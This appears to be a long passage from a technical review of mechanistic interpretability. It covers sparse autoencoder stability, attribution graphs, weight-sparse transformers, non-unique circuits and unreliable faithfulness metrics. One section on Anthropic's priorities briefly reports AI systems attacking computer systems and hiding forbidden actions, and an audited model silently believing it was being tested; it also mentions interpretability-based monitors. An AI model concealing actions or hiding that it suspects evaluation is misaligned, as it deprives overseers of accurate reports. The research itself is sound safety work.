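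SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, reported that over 90% of features recurred. In TopK SAEs, the overlap rose with longer training but fell when the dictionary grew or more features could be active at once. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

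### Stable features and shared subspaces

Counting matches between SAEs treats every feature as equally important, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features SAEs disagree on mostly contribute little. The disagreement therefore matters less than the count suggests. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a match and unstable if no more than 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

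To compare the importance of the two groups, they deleted features from the SAE's code and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction's accuracy and raised next-token prediction loss only modestly, while deleting the stable features did considerably more damage.

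Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A language model classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

The unstable features change direction individually from seed to seed, but together they occupy much the same region of the activation space, so they are not random either. The main directions of this region in one SAE approximate another SAE's region almost as well as that SAE's own main directions do. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on the data recovered the 80 almost every time,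 but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well.

Some SAE designs avoid most of the instability, though they reconstruct the activations less accurately. These are the results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Features active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
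|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained at several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training lowered the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs to about 8%, but no further. Pooling features from several SAEs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool, initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as accurately.

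These results support a good part of the original hope that undoing superposition gives repeatable parts. A researcher who builds a circuit out of stable features can expect another SAE training run to produce nearly the same ones, and can check this by training a few more SAEs. Researchers could also treat the region that the unstable features share as a single node, and patch or ablate it as a whole. But by one measure of its effective size, that region fills about 60% of the available dimensions, so saying that a circuit uses it is much vaguer than saying that the circuit uses a feature for country names in citations.

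The results do not show that an unstable feature is a reliable part of a circuit, and a circuit may need one. The deletion test averages over ordinary text, but a circuit usually concerns a narrow set of prompts, where a feature that is rarely active elsewhere could determine the answer. Features with matching decoder directions may also be active on different tokens. And because a circuit includes the connections between features, two runs could produce the same features but different circuits.

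### Features from untrained models

A feature can also recur, or have a convincing description, without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. In a third they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

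For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations for 100 features, then used them to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were those on which the feature was active. At the largest model size, explanations for the random transformers scored about as well as those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The trained model had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes. The random and trained transformers also often had similar scores on measures of reconstruction accuracy.

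This is probably because text is full of sparse, nameable properties, and a random network passes many of them on. Heap and colleagues showed with toy networks that a random network could preserve such structure or even add to it, but they did not settle which happens in transformers. They found that features from random models mostly responded to one token or a handful at every depth, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model builds abstractions from its input. SAEs fitted to the trained model may well contain learned features, but a good average explanation score is not enough to show this.

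Stability across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Tests against known facts also distinguish trained models from random ones. In a study of chess models that Shi and colleagues review, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the board position from SAE features. The score was 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. But simple classifiers trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of what the model represented.

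In a related control, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real model but fixed parts of each SAE at their random starting values, or let them change only slightly. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, these SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their explanations, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also did as well as normal SAEs on a test of editing the model's behaviour through the features (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE can therefore score well on these tests without learning the right directions.

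The survey also reports a result that is closer to circuit research and more favourable to SAEs. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few SAE features in GPT-2 small could have the same effect on IOI as patching in an activation from another prompt. A trained dictionary did this much better than one with random, fixed directions, so trained SAE features evidently capture something about this circuit that random directions do not. But several different dictionaries could pass this test, because it only requires that the features give the same control over the answer.

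An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing almost all of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this in another experiment, where they generated activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with one dictionary entry per direction. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. This ranking may not carry over to language models, whose features are correlated and differ in frequency.

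### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model and leaves out how the model computes one feature from another. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, add the computation. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of copying an activation. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The construction then takes four steps:

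1. Swap the model's MLP blocks for the transcoder features. The result is the replacement model, which only approximates the original.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. At every layer and token, record the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement's, and add it back as an error term. Fix the attention patterns at the values they took in this run, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
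3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is simply the first feature's activity multiplied by a constant, so the contributions add up without any remainder.
4. Discard the features and edges that have little influence on the output, and group similar features so that a person can read what is left.

The researchers then test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and comparing the change in its answer with the change the graph predicts. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes.

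The error terms make the copy exact, but each one is a node in the graph with outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so any part of the answer that passes through it can't be traced further back. The attention patterns are also fixed, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head read from that token. In IOI, much of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described consists of heads changing where other heads attend.

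An attribution graph is therefore a claim about a single run. Another prompt would have different active features, attention patterns and error terms, so it could produce a different graph even if it asked the same question. Limiting the graph to one run helps in one way, because it leaves out most interference weights. But a claim about a task requires graphs for many prompts and a way to decide which of their parts are the same. The graphs may also depend on the transcoder's training seed, since a transcoder trained with another seed might divide the same computation into different features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to the whole approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, arguing that circuits found this way may partly reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanism.

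### Training the overlap away

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons. The circuit consists of the model's own neurons and weights, so researchers can study the mechanism without a second network.

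To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when every other node was replaced with its average over the training data. A node is a small unit such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is one nonzero weight. At the same accuracy, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

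The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, which gave Gao and colleagues some hope of tracing such circuits without any task prompts. But only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning beyond the task, across the training data.

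A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens to estimate how deeply the lists are nested, and another turns the estimate into a yes-or-no answer. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so this mechanism should fail on long lists. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability did fail on them, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Still, Gao and colleagues chose their circuits by hand for apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. A small circuit can also depend on its template as much as a large one.

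*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the idea to single weights. In sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could each be explained separately. This was not true of the dense comparison models, where one weight may contribute differently to many circuits.

At a fixed total size, a sparser model has simpler circuits but predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using learned "bridges" to translate activations between the two. The results are preliminary, and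 this method reintroduces a translation step that could add its own errors.

All of these methods assume that ordinary models are tangled. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now regards this as a misreading, because no later neuron reads the car feature back out of that combination. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, almost all the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata took the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function and another 7% or so had two related functions.

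If this is right, researchers could build circuits from neurons and would not need a dictionary that changes with the seed. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations. This is a serious qualification because interference in the toy networks often consists of weak signals, and a neuron with one clear main function could still carry this interference.

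### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which did much to develop both SAEs and attribution graphs, no longer treats full decomposition as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

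Some of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers may catch less by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier.

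*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true explanations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so, which the researchers corroborated with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

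## Models with known mechanisms: whether the tests can pick out the right circuit

A dictionary of repeatable features would give researchers better parts for circuits, but they would still have to decide which ones to include. They mostly decide by faithfulness. In an ordinary language model they can't check whether this picks out the right circuit, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the field has no agreed way to find the one correct circuit in a real transformer.

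Researchers therefore test their methods where they know more in advance. Some use networks so small that they can try every possible circuit. Others train a network to follow a program of their choice. Others train a network in the ordinary way on a task with fixed rules, which is a weaker option because they know the structure of the task but not how the network solves it.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

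Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. A gate fits a neuron if some threshold separates the activations where the gate should output 1 from those where it should output 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

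Working in the opposite direction, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested each candidate by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 assignments of neurons to values that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. They use the statistical term non-identifiability for this problem, in which several incompatible explanations pass the same tests, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

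The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These counts overstate the variety somewhat, because two circuits that differ by only one harmless connection are counted separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit that gets four cases right is perfect. A language-model circuit has to handle more varied inputs, but researchers accept much less than perfect agreement from it.

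The search for a matching algorithm needs a further assumption, usually that matches are linear, so that each intermediate value corresponds to a direction or set of directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. Their flexible nonlinear mappings matched language models with random weights to an IOI algorithm with 100% accuracy on the same kind of swapping test. Allowing only linear matches prevents this, but it relies on the same assumption about how models represent features as the theory of superposition.

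### Several circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a search can look for alternatives on purpose. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a method that learns which edges to keep by minimising

loss = task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap

Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The last term, which the paper adds, penalises edges chosen in an earlier search.

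For IOI in GPT-2, the searches found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test example. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by between 0.05 and 0.11, and nearly all reached at least 92% accuracy. Different random starting points produced much of this variety even without the penalty. Across 20 such searches on IOI, only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them.

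Chen and colleagues trace this to superposition. If many edges each add a small vector to the signal that determines the answer, different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total, as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 both make 6. The number of possible sets grows so fast with model size that such coincidences become unavoidable. A slightly different total still gives the same answer as long as the right name scores far enough above the others. The proof shows that alternative sets exist, but not that the model relies on each of them.

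Chen and colleagues believe that the alternatives are all active whenever the model does the task, but their completeness test gives some reason to doubt this. Removing the first IOI circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The second circuit therefore can't make up for the loss of the first. It may need some of the 96 edges the two circuits share, or the rest of the damaged model may disrupt it.

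Chen and colleagues intersected the IOI circuits they had found, and the 11 edges the circuits shared still scored over 90% on their own. Three edges were enough for 86.7%. These lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The head is one of the Negative Name Movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the scores of names they attend to. When the inputs that steer its attention are zero, the head can't distinguish one token from another. It probably attends to all of them equally and so lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's. This would solve most IOI prompts, but as a side effect of the ablation, not in the way the intact model solves them.

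A stricter training objective makes the circuits more alike. Another search method gives excluded edges their values from a corrupted prompt. With this method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when training rewarded only choosing the right name, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's entire output distribution. Some of the variety therefore comes from using too weak an objective, though an overlap of 0.34 is still far from agreement.

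Plain redundancy, as in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical circuits, may explain some of the rest. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats two such alternatives as the inputs to an OR gate. A search that favours small circuits drops one of the inputs. A model with ten such gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits, each a fragment of the same mechanism. Most searches only copy corrupted signals into a clean run, which can't reveal both inputs, so the paper proposes also copying clean signals into a corrupted run.

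### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers reply that a circuit can be useful without being the only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition, and argues for judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Chen and colleagues likewise maintain that their circuits are meaningful, even though none is *the* mechanism for its task. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

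The comparison with physics is too favourable to circuits, because the two versions of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two circuits are known to agree only on the prompts researchers tested, under the ablation they chose. On new prompts the circuits may disagree, and a researcher who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour needs to know which one to trust. This choice matters more in some cases than in others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes structurally different circuits in Pythia models as interchangeable, but the alternatives in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. The argument from usefulness is therefore strongest when researchers state a circuit's purpose and test it for that purpose.

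### Models trained to follow a program

In a tiny network, many circuits may be equally right. To find out whether a search can recover one particular circuit, researchers need a model in which they have decided the answer. A tool called Tracr can translate a short program directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero and the result looks nothing like a trained model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow such programs:

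1. Assign each intermediate variable of the program to a component of the new network.
2. Run the program on one input, but give one variable the value it has on a second input. Make the same swap in the assigned component, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
3. Swap the activation of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise any change in the output.
4. Penalise wrong answers in ordinary runs too.

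The third step was new. Without it, the assigned components passed their tests but other components still affected the output, so the intended circuit was only part of the real one. The benchmark contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one that follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because training the models to perfect scores had left the gradients very small. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which covered a few tasks and included circuits found by hand, had shown no significant difference between these two methods.

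Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Tan and colleagues, who added eight models to the benchmark, report median values of about 0.95 for two newer methods. An AUROC of 0.95 can still leave many edges outside the circuit ranked above edges in it. If 20 of a model's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, a circuit edge ranks, on average, below about 49 edges outside the circuit.

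Even in these models, which components appear to belong to the circuit depends on the test. Replacing the activations of components outside the known circuit with activations from other inputs, or with averages, has no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) does. Training stopped these components from passing on anything that varies between inputs, but they can still add a constant that the rest of the network needs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

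### When the worse circuit scores higher

A search usually keeps the circuit with the best score, so even a good search fails if the score is wrong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a worse circuit can get a higher faithfulness score than a better one of the same size. They gave each circuit two scores:

- F, the faithfulness score, is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, averaged over 100 prompts.
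- Q, the behaviour score, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the full model. For Greater-Than, the task of completing a later year, it is the percentage of valid answers.

Q always uses resampling ablation, while F uses resampling, averages or zeros. If B is the better circuit by Q and W the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

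They first tested this without any search. For each of 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four with circuits that earlier researchers had found in language models, they took the known circuit and swapped some of its parts for the same number of parts from outside it. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of edited circuits. On Greater-Than, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse by Q. On one InterpBench task, 72% of the edited circuits scored higher than the known circuit under zero ablation despite having a lower Q.

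Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times each per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the misranking rates on the four language-model tasks:

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (subnetwork probing on edges) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

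Under resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4% of the comparisons favoured the worse circuit. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss in Q of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. Q is based on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one point is about three answers in 300, and some of the reversals could be sampling noise between circuits that are about equally good. Losses were larger with zeros than with resampling, at 11.75 points for Edge-SP. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence did not remove the problem.

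Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs come from other prompts, averages or zeros. One circuit may score higher than another because these inputs disrupt it less, even if it is no closer to how the model normally works.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on the second set of prompts and the difference in Q was at least half a point. For each pair, they kept both circuits unchanged but restored the original signals to some of the excluded connections. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, then checked the successful ones on new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, a selection at the lowest level was enough, typically one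 that restored 17 connections into a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, though 50 attempts per pair is a generous allowance. The largest selections restored about 80% of the groups of excluded connections, so little of the original ablation remained. Geng and colleagues warn that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself. They therefore use restoration to diagnose the problem and don't propose it as a better score.

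This study judges which circuit is better by Q, which also depends on an ablation. Q compares answers while the rest of the model runs on signals from other prompts, so it can be distorted in the same way as F. When F uses zeros and disagrees with Q, the disagreement is partly due to the different ablations, and the only reason to favour Q is the general preference for resampling. Geng and colleagues offer some support for Q: the known InterpBench circuits score at least 97% on it, and average scores fall as edits replace more of a circuit. But they also say that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. The published circuit for completing Python documentation has a Q of only 34%, and circuits from three of the four search methods did better on average. The study shows that selecting circuits by faithfulness can favour one that behaves worse, but it can't show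 how often this selects the wrong mechanism.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, provides similar evidence from a comparison with Wang and colleagues' hand-made IOI circuit. It used several versions of EAP to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The version whose heads best matched the hand-made circuit had an overlap of 0.50 and a faithfulness of 0.22 under zero ablation, while plain EAP had a lower overlap of 0.43 but a higher faithfulness of 0.88.

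### A proof task with known rules

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied how researchers decide that two models share a circuit. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a simple task, the model has proofs of p and of q and must prove "p and q". In a compound task, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it has to choose the left side and then combine p and q as before. The names and irrelevant premises change at random while the rules stay fixed.

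Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.67, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten. This was weak evidence of a common circuit, because many heads had the same number of connections and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

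Comparing connections gave a different result. The connections were grouped by layer, type of component and role in the simple and compound tasks. The ten highest-scoring groups overlapped by 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline for the sparse model was already 0.75 to 0.77.

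The low figures rule out the claim, which rested on a tie-breaking rule, that the two models share a set of heads. They don't show that the models solve the task differently, because head numbers are arbitrary within a layer, and in an example that Sheng and Fu traced, both models followed the same broad route through different components. Sheng and Fu want researchers to report tie-breaking rules along with a random baseline, and *Position* (2026) similarly calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims.

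Because the rules were known, Sheng and Fu could also test the circuits more directly. They took the parts of each compound-task circuit that were not in the circuits for its simpler steps and removed them from the sparse model. Accuracy on the compound tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed above 99%. So these circuits contained parts specific to combining steps, even though the overlap scores provided little information about them.

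### From small models to large ones

Failures in small models are more informative about large ones than successes are. If a test accepts thousands of incompatible explanations of a network with a handful of neurons, passing it can't guarantee that an explanation of a language model is unique. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the number of explanations rose with network size and fell with the number of tasks. Language models are larger and perform many more tasks, so the counts from small networks don't tell us how many explanations to expect in a language model.

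A method that succeeds on InterpBench may still fail on a language model. Each benchmark model performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say that this leaves too few features for superposition to appear. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a search works when many tasks share the same parts. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each model to implement many circuits at once, which would make the benchmark more like a language model. Geng and colleagues found more misranking in the language-model tasks than in InterpBench (18.0% against 8.7% under resampling, and 41.2% against 28.9% with zeros). However, the two groups of tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this to superposition.

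Researchers can test every subset of a group of parts in a real language model if the group is small. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. For each of about 30 two-step questions in three smaller models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, set them to their activations from the question's first step, and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets. Setting all 12 usually switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, while setting 12 random neurons never did.

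A few neurons were often enough to switch the preference, and different sets of neurons could do it. Among the questions where the full group switched the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common each did so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had given the right answer a small lead, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so this difference is only a hint. It fits Chen and colleagues' argument in one respect, because a small lead is easier to overturn, so more combinations of neurons can do it.

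Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that passed the usual checks without encoding the question's content. Setting them to zero reduced the model's lead for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant from question to question and so didn't distinguish one capital from another.

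## Repeated measurement: same model and task, different sample or method

Yavuz's 12 neurons seemed important or unimportant depending on the ablation, although the model and task were the same. Whole circuits can be just as sensitive to how researchers measure them. We can think of a circuit as an estimate, like an opinion poll result, that depends on which prompts the researcher drew and on how they ablated, scored, averaged and selected the edges.

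When researchers repeat a measurement, they may get a different faithfulness score, a different set of edges, or a circuit that gives different answers. One of these can change without the others. For example, the same circuit can score differently if researchers change how they ablate the rest of the model, and two searches can return different edges that do the task about equally well.

### One circuit, many scores

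Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave the first systematic warning about such scores. They took circuits that other researchers had published, kept the circuits as they were, and varied the test. A researcher who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons or learned features)
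- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
- what to insert (zeros, noise, an average or a value from another prompt)
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to remove clean signals from a clean run or restore them to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

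Miller and colleagues' main case was Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had a reported faithfulness of 87%. The circuit was described as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens, but it was tested by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those the circuit doesn't list. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted edges instead, the score rose substantially. With mean ablation at the specified tokens, which is the test that best fits the original claim, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit usually scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating at every token lowered the scores. Replacing averages with values from other prompts also lowered them, although for edges this difference was not statistically significant. Some combinations of choices gave scores below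 0%.

The score was also consistently higher for prompts in which the repeated name comes first, as in the John-and-Mary example, than for those in which it comes second. It rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages for mean ablation. In their blog post of the same title, Miller and colleagues report that averages over about four prompts reproduced the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

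Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which gives 1.85 / 2.05 = 90% in this example. Dividing first gives 80% and 500%, which average to 290%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real IOI data.

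Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. The circuit that completes Python docstrings (documentation) scored much better when ablated edges were replaced with averages than with values from other prompts. Limiting the circuit to the tokens named in its description lowered its scores, which suggests that the model does significant work at other tokens. The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling it is 0%, because the inserted values come from an athlete in a different sport and support a wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy under resampling was also 0%. The circuit was only meant to show where the model recalls the sport, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it shows how much the inserted values can lower a score.

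### How the ablation helps define the task

Whether an edge appears to matter can depend on what replaces its signal, as in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that translates programs into weights. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt doesn't affect the output. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

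The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task. Conmy and colleagues had assumed that it does, since their reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation. But their search methods used resampling, which can't detect that edge, so the methods looked worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the reference and let all three methods score edges, each recovered that circuit perfectly.

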